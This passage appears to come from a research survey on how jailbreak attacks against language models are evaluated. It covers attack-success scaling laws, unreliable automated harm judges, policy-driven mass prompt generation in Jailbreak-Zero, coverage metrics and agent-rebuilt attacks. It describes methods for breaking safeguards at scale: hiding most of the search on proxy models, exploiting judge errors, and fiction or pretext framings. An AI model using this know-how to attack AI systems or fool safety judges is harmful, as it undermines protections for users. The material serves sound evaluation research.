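*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputed the fixed power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a request's chance of success roughly follows a bell curve. This leaves fewer extremely hard requests than the beta distribution does, so the exponent grows with N. In tests with up to 10,000 altered versions of 400 requests, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

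Other researchers had reported that the failure rate eventually stops following a power law and declines exponentially. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. A list of 400 requests has a hardest one, and once attacks have succeeded on the others, the remaining failure rate is that request's (1 − p)^N. A longer list would delay the change.

The forecasts support Biroli's model. When fitted to at most 100 altered versions, it predicted the share of unbroken requests at larger budgets to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models. Feng and colleagues' method was off by factors of about 1.7 and almost 2. A fixed law fitted to a short run will tend to underestimate how often an attacker who keeps trying can succeed. Hughes and colleagues had noticed that their forecasts were too low on the models with the highest final rates.

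Biroli's evidence is limited, however, to five open models with between three and nine billion parameters. Most of the tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which requires access to the weights, although a smaller test with altered spelling gave similar results. In a human audit of one model, only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The exponent drifted with both judges, so the shape of the curve is better established than its height.

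For most evaluators, the choice of law matters less than measuring more than one point. On the smaller Qwen model, the two laws' forecasts diverged only when fewer than one request in 1,000 remained unbroken. Neither law applies to attacks such as PAIR that learn from earlier replies, because their tries are not independent. Evaluators have to run those attacks with a larger budget to find out how well they do.

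### What a fair report contains

The first requirement is a curve that shows the success rate at several budgets, because the better attack at one budget can be the worse one at another. In an example from Feng and colleagues, random text changes did worse on GPT-4.1-mini than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes, when each had one try. By 15 tries the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

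The curve is useful only if readers know whether a success means one reply, any of K replies or the best fixed prompt, and whether the researchers developed the attack on the same requests and target they used for the final score. Chouldechova and colleagues often could not find this out, because papers defined the rate ambiguously and the published code left out the calculation. An error in how the rate was measured is hard to correct later unless the researchers kept a record of every attempt, which Nguyen and colleagues also recommend.

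The judge's settings belong in the report for the same reason. *The Great Pretender* (2026) tested four attacks on five models and found that changing the threshold for success could move the rate by up to 54 points. Changing the number of replies generated moved it by 12 to 30. The paper proposes a minimum standard that requires researchers to report both settings, the number of times the judge scored each reply, and confidence intervals. The work is meant to support MLCommons' security benchmarks.

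An evaluation should plot the attack's curve alongside one for plain repetition, and preferably one for Best-of-N, using the same requests, judge and budget. The gap between the curves measures how much the attack's design adds.

The last item is uncertainty. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, because the usual approximation works badly for rates near 0 or 1. For an observed rate r on n requests, the 95% interval is

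[ r + z²/(2n) ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If an attack fails on all 100 requests, the usual formula gives a confidence interval of zero width, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. For plain repetition's success rate of 83% on 160 questions, the Wilson interval runs from about 76% to 88%, so LAA's 88% lies at its upper edge. These intervals account only for random variation in which requests were sampled, not for a biased judge or harmless questions.

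### When the conditions do not apply

A well-measured success rate can still be poor evidence about safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds on the Microsoft study and asks how much a failed attack should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the attack instead breaks 85% of safe models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5, even though its success rate on unsafe models is the same. These rates are invented, and in practice nobody has a set of models known to be safe on which to measure the success rate for safe models.

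Kaur also calculates how much evidence a clean result on a fixed test provides. If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the odds that the true failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. A test of ordinary size can therefore support a claim about common failures but hardly any claim about rare ones. Below a failure rate of about 0.13%, a single observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

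Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their two conditions to red teaming used only to show that a failure is possible. A team looking for failures to fix doesn't need a distribution of goals, a counting rule or a baseline unless it calculates an attack success rate and compares it with another system's.

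## A human check of the automated judges

Whether a study meets Microsoft's condition of measurement validity depends heavily on its judge, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies rarely report how well their judge works on each target. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people read 6,642 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and the readers found only about 22% of them harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance at telling the harmful replies from the rest. The replies in this sample were unusually hard to judge, so these figures don't describe how judges perform on ordinary replies, but a long search for jailbreaks tends to produce many such hard cases.

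### Earlier checks against human opinion

When Chao and colleagues chose a judge for PAIR, they asked three experts to label 100 prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks. They then compared six automated judges with the experts' majority verdict:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
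| Rule-based check from the GCG paper | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Small fine-tuned BERT model | 66% | 4% | 74% |

"Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" uses Llama Guard as the judge and says it had the lowest false-alarm rate, but the BERT model's was lower. Llama Guard was still a reasonable choice, because PAIR usually needs only a few more queries after a missed jailbreak, whereas a false alarm is wrongly counted as a success.

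The 7% false-alarm rate cannot have held for every target. PAIR sent about 9,000 prompts to Claude-2, and Llama Guard flagged none of the replies. At a rate of 7%, it would have flagged about 630. A judge's error rate depends on the replies it classifies, and Claude-2 probably gave plain refusals, which are easier to recognise than the harmless replies in the experts' sample.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that most judges checked whether the target had refused, when they should have checked whether its reply would help an attacker. The researchers had tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but got mostly empty or incoherent replies.

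Their own judge, StrongREJECT, is a language model that follows a scoring guide. It gives each reply

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The researchers compared this judge with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, and a scoring prompt from the PAIR paper overrated them by 0.15. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's judge each overrated them by 0.01.

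Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks often make a model less capable, which helps explain why the older judges gave such overly high scores. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without refusal training, so that any drop in the score had to come from worse answers. The jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on harmless exam questions.

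### What people found in the flagged replies

Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench. They attacked four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters: two versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. The five attacks were plain requests sent repeatedly, GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide its search.

A small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT scored every reply, and people labelled only replies that scored above 0.5. This kept the work manageable, since most attempts fail and Best-of-N made as many as 10,000 attempts per request. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves, and paid workers who had first passed a quiz labelled the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

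The readers scored replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the percentages are swapped. The counts give 22% harmful and 78% harmless, which fits the paper's remark that there were fewer replies at higher harm scores.

Nearly four in five flagged replies were therefore false alarms, even though the readers used a lenient rule. They judged whether the target was trying to comply, not whether its information was correct, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

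The researchers tested the four other judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 of the labelled replies. They selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target. On replies to plain requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's judge ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for the larger Gemma. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average.

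Changing the score needed for a success would not have solved the problem. On Llama's replies, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% of the time (for GCG-REINFORCE) and 64% of the time (for GCG), compared with 50% for guessing.

### How judge errors enter the success rate

For an attack with one reply per request, let a be the true share of requests on which it succeeds. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of harmless replies that it flags. The expected measured rate is

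expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each give harmful replies to half of all requests, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But the expected attack success rate, as scored by the judge, is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

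In practice, automated judges make more mistakes on some models and topics than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error on other models. Timm and colleagues report that FAR.AI's panel of three judges flagged 7.6% of harmless replies about chemical threats and under 3% in every other domain. The panel missed 11.4% of jailbreaks in cyber but a third of those in biology.

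The style of a reply can also affect a judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), small stylistic changes that left the replies just as harmful raised one judge's rate of missed jailbreaks by up to 24 percentage points. A model may therefore look safe because of how it writes.

### Why other tests rate the same judges highly

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two other sets of human-labelled replies. HarmBench's judge matched the human labels on 88.3% of the first set, and StrongREJECT matched them on 89.5% of the first and 93.0% of the second. These results are compatible with the "coin flip" because StrongREJECT had already wrongly labelled every harmless reply in Schwinn and colleagues' sample as harmful. Their test shows that other judges often misjudge the same replies, but not that they misjudge half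 of all replies.

The rarity of real jailbreaks also matters. A judge's precision is the share of its flagged replies that are truly harmful:

p = TPR × a / [TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)]

FAR.AI's panel caught 76.4% of harmful replies and flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. If 20% of replies were harmful, about 89% of the panel's flags would be correct. If only 1% were harmful, just 25% would be. An attack that sends thousands of prompts to a model that nearly always refuses is much closer to the second case, so most flags can be wrong even with a good judge.

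A judge can also agree with people often but have low precision. In Mu's second set, only 73 of 330 replies were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that flagged none of the replies would have agreed with people 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were jailbreaks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on general tasks in *Reliability without Validity* and similarly warn that simple agreement overstates a judge's ability because it doesn't correct for chance.

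### More attempts bring more false alarms

When one flagged reply is enough to count a behaviour as broken, more attempts raise the chance of a false success as well as a real one. If a target never gives harmful help and the judge flags each reply independently with probability f, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With f at 0.1%, that chance is 9% after 90 attempts, 40% after 512 and almost 100% after 10,000. At 10,000 attempts per behaviour, a judge that is right 99.9% of the time would therefore make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on nearly every behaviour.

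Best-of-N was the attack most affected by the judges' false alarms. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, it had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. Its inventors read every apparent success themselves, so this does not undermine the high rates they reported.

An attack that uses the judge's score can also end up exploiting the judge's mistakes over many steps. GCG-REINFORCE favours prompts whose replies score well, whether or not the replies are harmful. JailJudge's 48% on GCG-REINFORCE's replies fits this explanation, but establishing it would require finding the same weakness in other judges.

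The researchers also followed several attacks from early steps to late ones. The harmfulness people saw in the replies stayed roughly flat, and the judges did not become more accurate. Schwinn and colleagues take this as evidence that the attacks mainly overcome refusals and don't make the replies more harmful. But people read only flagged replies, so an attack could have raised the number of harmful replies considerably without changing the average harmfulness of the flagged ones.

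### Correcting for false alarms

If a share p of a judge's flags is correct and the judge has flagged k replies for a behaviour, the chance that at least one of them is truly harmful is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the study's overall precision of 22%, one flagged reply means a 22% chance that the target has really failed. The chance rises to 53% with three flagged replies and 92% with ten. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to collect several flagged replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. Limbach and colleagues corrected IHO's success rates by averaging the chance of a real failure over all behaviours.

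The comparison that put Best-of-N last used a cruder correction, which multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. Suppose an attack gets flagged replies on 90% of behaviours and the judge's precision is 20%. Multiplying gives a corrected rate of 18%, but if each of those behaviours has ten flagged replies, the formula above gives 80%. Best-of-N's last place is therefore a fair guide to its results for anyone who stops at the first flagged reply, but a weaker guide to how many behaviours it can break with its full budget.

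A weakness of the formula is that it assumes the judge's errors are independent. Successive GCG suffixes may differ by only one token and produce nearly identical replies, and a judge that misreads one will probably misread the others. If the judge makes the same mistake on all ten flagged replies, they provide no more evidence than one.

The judges' errors also cluster by request, since their accuracy varied widely between behaviours. If precision were 40% for half the behaviours and 4% for the other half, it would still average 22%. With ten flagged replies per behaviour, the chance that at least one is a real success would be 99% in the first group and 34% in the second, or 66% overall. Using the average precision for every behaviour would give 92%.

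An evaluator could estimate precision separately for each combination of behaviour, attack and target, but this takes a lot of labelling. Schwinn and colleagues' design has 2,000 combinations, so even 6,642 labels provide only about three for each.

The correction also ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, although FAR.AI's panel had a much higher rate of misses than of false alarms. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only flagged replies, so the number of jailbreaks StrongREJECT missed cannot be estimated from their data. Correcting for both kinds of error requires human labels for a random sample of unflagged replies as well, even though most of these will be refusals.

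### Panels, easier requests and better judges

Adding more judges did not solve the problem in this study. For several behaviours the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that all the other judges had misjudged. This is a reason to be cautious about panels such as the one Franco used on the Claude models, although those judges were general-purpose models from five companies and may not share the weaknesses of the four classifiers tested here.

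Schwinn and colleagues also released two sets of test material. JudgeStressTest contains 971 replies that at most one of the four judges classified correctly, and developers can use it to test new judges. ReliableBench keeps the 41 behaviours that were easiest to judge, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain may be luck, because the researchers chose the behaviours and measured the improvement on the same data. A test limited to these behaviours would also cover fewer risks. If judges struggle with subtle propaganda, for example, removing it makes the score more reliable but leaves that risk untested.

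A better-designed judge may help more. JADES, the most accurate judge in Mu's comparison, breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. But Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues got nearly the opposite ranking on 262 replies from Mu's first set in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026). JADES was right on 81.3% of them and StrongREJECT on 92.0%. Wu and colleagues ran both methods on a different language model and left out partly successful replies. Evaluators therefore need to validate a judge's method together with the model that runs it.

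Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND built *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool for this kind of validation. It makes edits that should leave a judge's score unchanged, such as new formatting, and others that should change it. In early tests of four judges on four benchmarks, none was reliable throughout.

### Intent to comply or usable instructions

Schwinn and colleagues' rule of labelling intent and the similar rule in HarmBench are suitable for testing refusal training, but less so for estimating how much an attacker gains.

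Wu and colleagues built SEAV, a judge for the second purpose. It splits a reply into steps, checks each step against web sources, checks whether the steps are in a workable order and then scores whether someone could carry out the procedure. They applied it to multi-step replies that four public benchmarks had counted as successful jailbreaks. SEAV rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of these replies on three benchmarks and none on the fourth. Nobody independently checked the rejections, so the percentages measure how often SEAV disagreed with the original labels, not how often those labels were wrong.

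The researchers also tried SEAV on 154 replies in which models had deliberately given a false answer instead of refusing. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of these as jailbreaks, unsurprisingly, since it rewards specific and convincing text. SEAV still accepted 42.2%. It accepted only 18.2% when the researchers used a different language model to run the checks and a different search service, so the choice of model matters a good deal here too.

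At about $200 per 1,000 replies, SEAV would cost roughly $1,300 for the replies in Schwinn and colleagues' study. That is affordable for a final check but not for scoring every attempt in a long search. Wu and colleagues suggest using a cheap judge first and sending only doubtful or high-risk replies to SEAV, though they have not tested this.

They also warn against relying on correctness where the target should always refuse. If a model gives faulty instructions for making a biological weapon, SEAV may record a failed jailbreak even though the model's safeguards have failed.

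## Jailbreak-Zero: measuring how much of a safety policy a test covers

Even a perfect judge can only determine whether the target complied with the requests it received, not how many other kinds of harmful request would have worked. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, tried to measure that breadth. Its black-box attack starts from the text of a safety policy instead of a list of forbidden requests. Tuning the attack purely for success more than doubled its success rate but made its prompts slightly less varied. A different choice of training examples increased both the success rate and the variety of prompts.

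### From example requests to a written policy

Benchmarks such as HarmBench test every attack on the same list of behaviours. Hu and colleagues object that no list can include every harm, and that a list takes time to extend whenever a company changes its rules. A developer can also train a model on the listed requests, so a better refusal rate may reflect only memorisation. Fixed lists of jailbreak techniques have a similar weakness.

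Jailbreak-Zero uses the policy behind Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which defines 14 categories of forbidden reply, from violent crimes to defamation. The attacker receives the name and definition of one category and may ask for anything that falls under it. The judge then decides whether the reply violates the policy.

This changes the meaning of the attack success rate. In a test that uses a list of behaviours, it is the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt works. In the policy test, it is the share of the attacker's prompts that work, so an attack with a 20% success rate can still have found thousands of jailbreaks.

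### Coverage, diversity and fidelity

The paper adds three measures to the success rate. Risk coverage is the share of policy categories in which the attack finds many different jailbreaks. If there are P categories and L languages, and the attack finds x distinct successful prompts for a given category and language, then

coverage = (number of category-language pairs with x > N) / (P × L)

The researchers set the budget at 10,000 prompts per pair and N at 1,000, so the success rate must exceed 10%. The program compares how much text two prompts share and discards near-copies. The formula allows for eight languages, which would give 112 pairs, but the reported scores are for English only.

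Semantic diversity is the average number of topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per category. A model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a clustering program counts each group of similar embeddings as one topic. The count depends on how close two prompts must be to share a group, so it is useful only for comparing attacks under the same setting.

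Fidelity measures how closely the prompts resemble real users' messages. It uses perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σₖ log π(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) )

Here π is the probability that a small model trained on real user prompts assigns to each token. Fidelity is the perplexity of real prompts divided by that of the generated ones, averaged over the categories. A score of 0.5 means the generated prompts have roughly twice the perplexity of real ones.

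The 10% threshold is strict. A category where 9% of prompts succeed counts as uncovered, although someone drawing prompts at random would need only about 11 tries on average to find a jailbreak. A category also counts as uncovered if the evaluator tested it thoroughly and the target resisted. Coverage therefore measures the breadth of the failures found rather than of the testing, and a low score can mean either a weak attack or a safe target.

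### Thousands of candidates at once

PAIR revises a prompt after each refusal. The basic version of Jailbreak-Zero never revises:

1. An open model, Gemma 3 27B, reads a policy category or a specific behaviour and writes 1,000 to 10,000 candidate prompts, without any human-written jailbreak strategies.
2. A smaller open model, standing in for the target, answers each candidate five times.
3. A judge labels every reply, and the candidate's score is the number of harmful ones.
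4. The program keeps the best candidates. In the policy tests, it keeps only those that drew five harmful replies out of five.

The tuned version then trains the attacker on pairs of successful and unsuccessful candidates, using direct preference optimisation, as IHO does. To increase diversity, the researchers repeatedly find the two most similar successful prompts in the training set and remove one. To increase fidelity, they add pairs in which both prompts succeeded but one reads more like a real user's message.

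### Results on a fixed list

The researchers first ran the basic version on 200 HarmBench behaviours. They generated 1,000 candidates for each, ranked them on two open models and sent the best 30 to the target. They compared it with other attacks, including J2, which uses a jailbroken model as the attacker over several turns.

| Attack | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
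| PAIR | 39.0% | 3.0% |
| Best-of-N | 88.7% | 78.0% |
| J2 | 97.5% | 60.5% |
| Jailbreak-Zero | 99.5% | 96.0% |

Hu and colleagues also had people check the apparent successes on these two models. The target received at most 30 queries per behaviour, compared with up to 10,000 for Best-of-N. But the two open models had already produced 10,000 replies per behaviour, so the target's provider could not see most of the work.

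A second comparison gave PAIR the same attacker model and number of attacker queries as Jailbreak-Zero. PAIR's success rate on Claude was 28.0%, compared with 92.0% for Jailbreak-Zero, so generating many prompts in parallel did much better than revising a few when both methods used the same strong attacker. Jailbreak-Zero's success depended heavily on the attacker model, and its rate on Claude fell to 30.5% when Vicuna-13B wrote the prompts. Replacing Jailbreak-Zero's instructions with PAIR's made almost no difference.

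The attack's success rate varied widely across newer reasoning models. It succeeded for 95.5% of behaviours on GPT-OSS-20B, 87.5% on GPT-OSS-120B and 56.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On GPT-5, it succeeded for 23% with low reasoning effort and none with medium effort. At medium effort, the service rejected most prompts with an error message, so the researchers suspect that a filter stopped them before the model could reply.

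### Trading success for variety

For the policy tests, the researchers attacked Llama 3.1 8B with 20,000 prompts per category. The basic attack covered nine of the 14 categories. After they trained the attacker on only those nine, it covered 13, so its successful methods had evidently carried over to four new kinds of harm. But it began to do worse on the new categories when trained on more than 3,000 examples per category.

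| Version of the attack | Categories covered | Average success rate | Topics per category | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Tuned for success | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Tuned for success and diversity | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Tuned for success and fidelity | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Tuned for all three | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

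Removing similar examples from the training set to increase variety lowered the success rate by 3.7 points and lost one category, but it raised the number of topics by 90%. That trade is usually worthwhile for an evaluator collecting failures to repair. Someone estimating how often real users will get harmful replies has more reason to favour fidelity, which lowered the success rate by 5.3 points and lost a few topics.

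The version tuned for all three goals beat the untuned attack on every measure. Hu and colleagues say this reached Pareto optimality, meaning that no measure can improve without another getting worse, but they tested too few combinations to establish that no better one exists.

The judge is a larger concern. Llama Guard 3 labelled the replies that the attacker trained on and then scored the trained attacker. It was also one of the four judges that did little better than chance on the difficult replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Requiring five harmful verdicts out of five removes many random errors, but not mistakes the judge makes every time. Some of the rise from 21.1% to 56.2% may therefore come from prompts that exploit the judge.

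The researchers also trained the target to refuse the prompts they had found, then tuned the attacker against the new version. After two rounds, the attack's success rate fell only from 48.4% to 39.4%, and its prompts still spanned more than 300 topics per category. A developer who tested the retrained model only on the old prompts could have missed most of the remaining weakness.

### Why a quick search can narrow a test

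An attack that stops at its first success on a behaviour does not search for a second kind of failure there. For example, when Chao and colleagues ran PAIR's role-play, logical-argument and authority approaches separately against Vicuna, role-play alone found 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks.

An evaluator could save queries by dropping argument and authority, and would lose only six successes. But the result does not show that these two approaches would have failed on the other 82 behaviours. If the evaluator never tries them, the developer learns only about role-play and may fix only that weakness.

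*AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, defines coverage as the share of known techniques that produce at least one success. This definition exposes the problem, because an attack that breaks many cases with a single technique has a high success rate but low coverage.

Suppose a target model has four weaknesses. Requests set in fiction get harmful help on 18 of 20 behaviours, and the other three weaknesses together affect 12. Attack A always uses fiction, while Attack B splits the same number of queries among four methods and so has fewer tries with the strongest one.

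| Result | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes through fiction | 18 | 8 |
| Successes through a professional pretext | 0 | 3 |
| Successes through a rare language | 0 | 2 |
| Successes through splitting up the request | 0 | 1 |
| Attack success rate | 90% | 70% |
| Distinct weaknesses exposed | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviours still open after a full repair of those weaknesses | 12 | 0 |

Attack B is more useful to the developer, despite its lower success rate. Repairs are rarely complete, so the zero is probably too low, but the developer would still know about all four weaknesses.

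Training an attacker only for success can narrow it further, as Perez and colleagues found in 2022. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the effect in three training runs at Microsoft. For each behaviour b, Tava calculated d, the average distance between the embeddings of the attacker's prompts, and compared it before and after training:

diversity retained = Σ_b d_b(trained) / Σ_b d_b(untrained)

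After 24 updates, the attackers retained 61% to 63% of their original diversity, while their first-attempt success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs, diversity increased at first, so a shorter experiment could have suggested the opposite conclusion. Tava used 26 behaviours and one pair of models. It did not train a comparison attacker that was also rewarded for diversity, so the runs show that success can rise while diversity falls, but not that a different reward would have prevented the fall.

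### Different wording, same weakness

A developer needs to know how many separate faults the prompts exploit. Counting topics or measuring distances between embeddings shows only how different the prompts look. A hundred prompts about a hundred crimes could all exploit the same fault, such as the model applying its rules less strictly to fiction.

Jailbreak-Zero describes nine strategies for three policy categories, and all nine give the harmful request a justifying context, such as a novel, a historical study or a security exercise. They may all exploit the vulnerability to changes of context that Franco found in the Claude models. *RedDarwin* (2026) similarly found that many different-looking attacks shared a fairly small set of mechanisms.

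Sorting prompts by technique, as AutoPI does, comes closer to counting a model's separate faults, but two techniques can still exploit the same fault. A more direct test would be to make the model resist one group of prompts, then check which others also stop working. Jailbreak-Zero's repeated safety training resembles this test, but it used all the successful prompts together, so it could not separate one fault from another.

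### Who decides what there is to cover

A coverage score also depends on how the policy's author divided up the harms. Llama Guard has one category for indiscriminate weapons, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as powerful explosives. FAR.AI treats the same subjects as four separate domains. Under Llama Guard's policy, an attack could cover the category with prompts about explosives alone. Defamation is also a single category, so it counts as much toward the score as all these weapons together.

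In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the subject much more finely, into 169 combinations of risk category, field of application and type of attack. They tested 46 models from 13 families. They used a white-box search on open models and tested closed models only with prompts developed on an open one.

The main attack succeeded on 74.8% of prompts against the open model OpenChat-3.5 but found failures in only 39.4% of risk categories. Against Zephyr-7B, another open model, it succeeded on 52.0% of prompts but found failures in 83.5% of categories. By success rate alone, Zephyr would look safer, although it failed on a much wider range of harms.

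The OpenChat figures also suggest that the test prompts are unevenly spread across categories. If both rates describe the same prompts, about three-quarters of them must belong to fewer than 40% of the categories, so those categories largely determine the success rate.

Coverage scores from Wu and colleagues' JailBound cannot be compared with Jailbreak-Zero's, because JailBound counts a category as covered after a single success, whereas Jailbreak-Zero requires more than 10% of prompts to succeed. A category where one prompt in 100 succeeds could count as covered in JailBound but not in Jailbreak-Zero. JailBound's lower threshold catches rare failures, but a single mistake by the judge can also cause a category to be counted as covered.

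The wording of the attacker's instructions also affects the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, subject and whether they defined harm. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same attacker, which used PAIR to make 22,500 attacks on five open models.

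Naming a harm more precisely in the instructions did not reliably make attacks more successful. On GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, but about 5% when they named a narrower risk. For psychological harm, though, the most specific instructions had the highest average success rate across the five models.

A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The two effects are similar, but the estimates are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five targets. Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", because testers are unlikely to find a harm they never test for.

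Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those that did not. Both comparisons rest on only five original templates, which also differed in other ways, so the examples and definitions may not have caused the differences. But the second result is directly relevant to Jailbreak-Zero, which gives its attacker a full definition of every harm. The paper did not test other wordings of the same policy, so a different wording might have let the attack cover some of the categories it missed.

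## Jailbreak Foundry: rebuilding published attacks to see whether results repeat

The researchers who design an attack usually also report its success rate, and other teams often get a different figure. Fang, Zheng and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks from the papers that described them (*Jailbreak Foundry*, February 2026). The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher.

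### Replaying, rerunning and rebuilding

People who ask whether a jailbreak result is reproducible may have any of three questions in mind:

| Question | What stays the same | Why the result might change |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: does the same prompt work again? | The saved prompt | The target's replies vary, or the target has changed |
| Rerun: does the same search find a jailbreak again? | The attack's code and settings | The search also takes a different path, or the attacker model or judge has changed |
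| Rebuild: does another team's version give the same rate? | The published description | The new version also differs from the original program |

An attack's overall success rate can be repeatable even when its individual prompts are not. Best-of-N's successful prompts worked again only about 30% of the time, but its overall success rate was regular enough for its inventors to forecast. A developer who wants to fix a particular failure needs a prompt that still works, while comparing two targets requires a stable success rate, even if the search finds different prompts each time.

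### How the agents rebuild an attack

Jailbreak Foundry divides the work among three language models:

1. A planner, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the paper and any code its authors released, and writes a detailed plan.
2. A coder, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, turns the plan into a program and checks that it runs.
3. An auditor, GPT-5.1 Codex, compares the program with the plan line by line. The coder corrects the differences, and the two repeat this step up to a set limit.
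4. The system runs the attack on the original paper's dataset and target, with the original judge where possible, and compares the success rates.

The agents took 28 minutes on average to write an attack. They had the original code for 22 attacks and only the paper for the other eight. For three attacks, GPT-4o replaced the human judges who had scored the originals.

The choice of planner can determine whether a published result appears to replicate. When Fang and colleagues used a different model, Kimi K2.5, as the planner, the success rate of an attack called GTA fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%. An evaluator who had only the 46% version might have concluded that GTA's inventors had exaggerated its success rate.

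### Why the average gap is so small

Let pᵢ be the published success rate of attack i and rᵢ the rebuilt one. The two summary figures are

mean deviation = (1/30) × Σᵢ (rᵢ − pᵢ) = +0.26 points

mean absolute gap = (1/30) × Σᵢ |rᵢ − pᵢ| = 5.7 points

In the mean deviation, a rate that is too high cancels one that is too low. The largest misses in each direction, +20 and −16, average +2 points, although the typical error of the pair is 18. The mean absolute gap ignores the direction of each miss and is therefore the better guide to how far a single rebuilt attack may be from its paper. (Three gaps in the paper's table do not match the rates beside them. The rates give a mean absolute gap of 5.9.)

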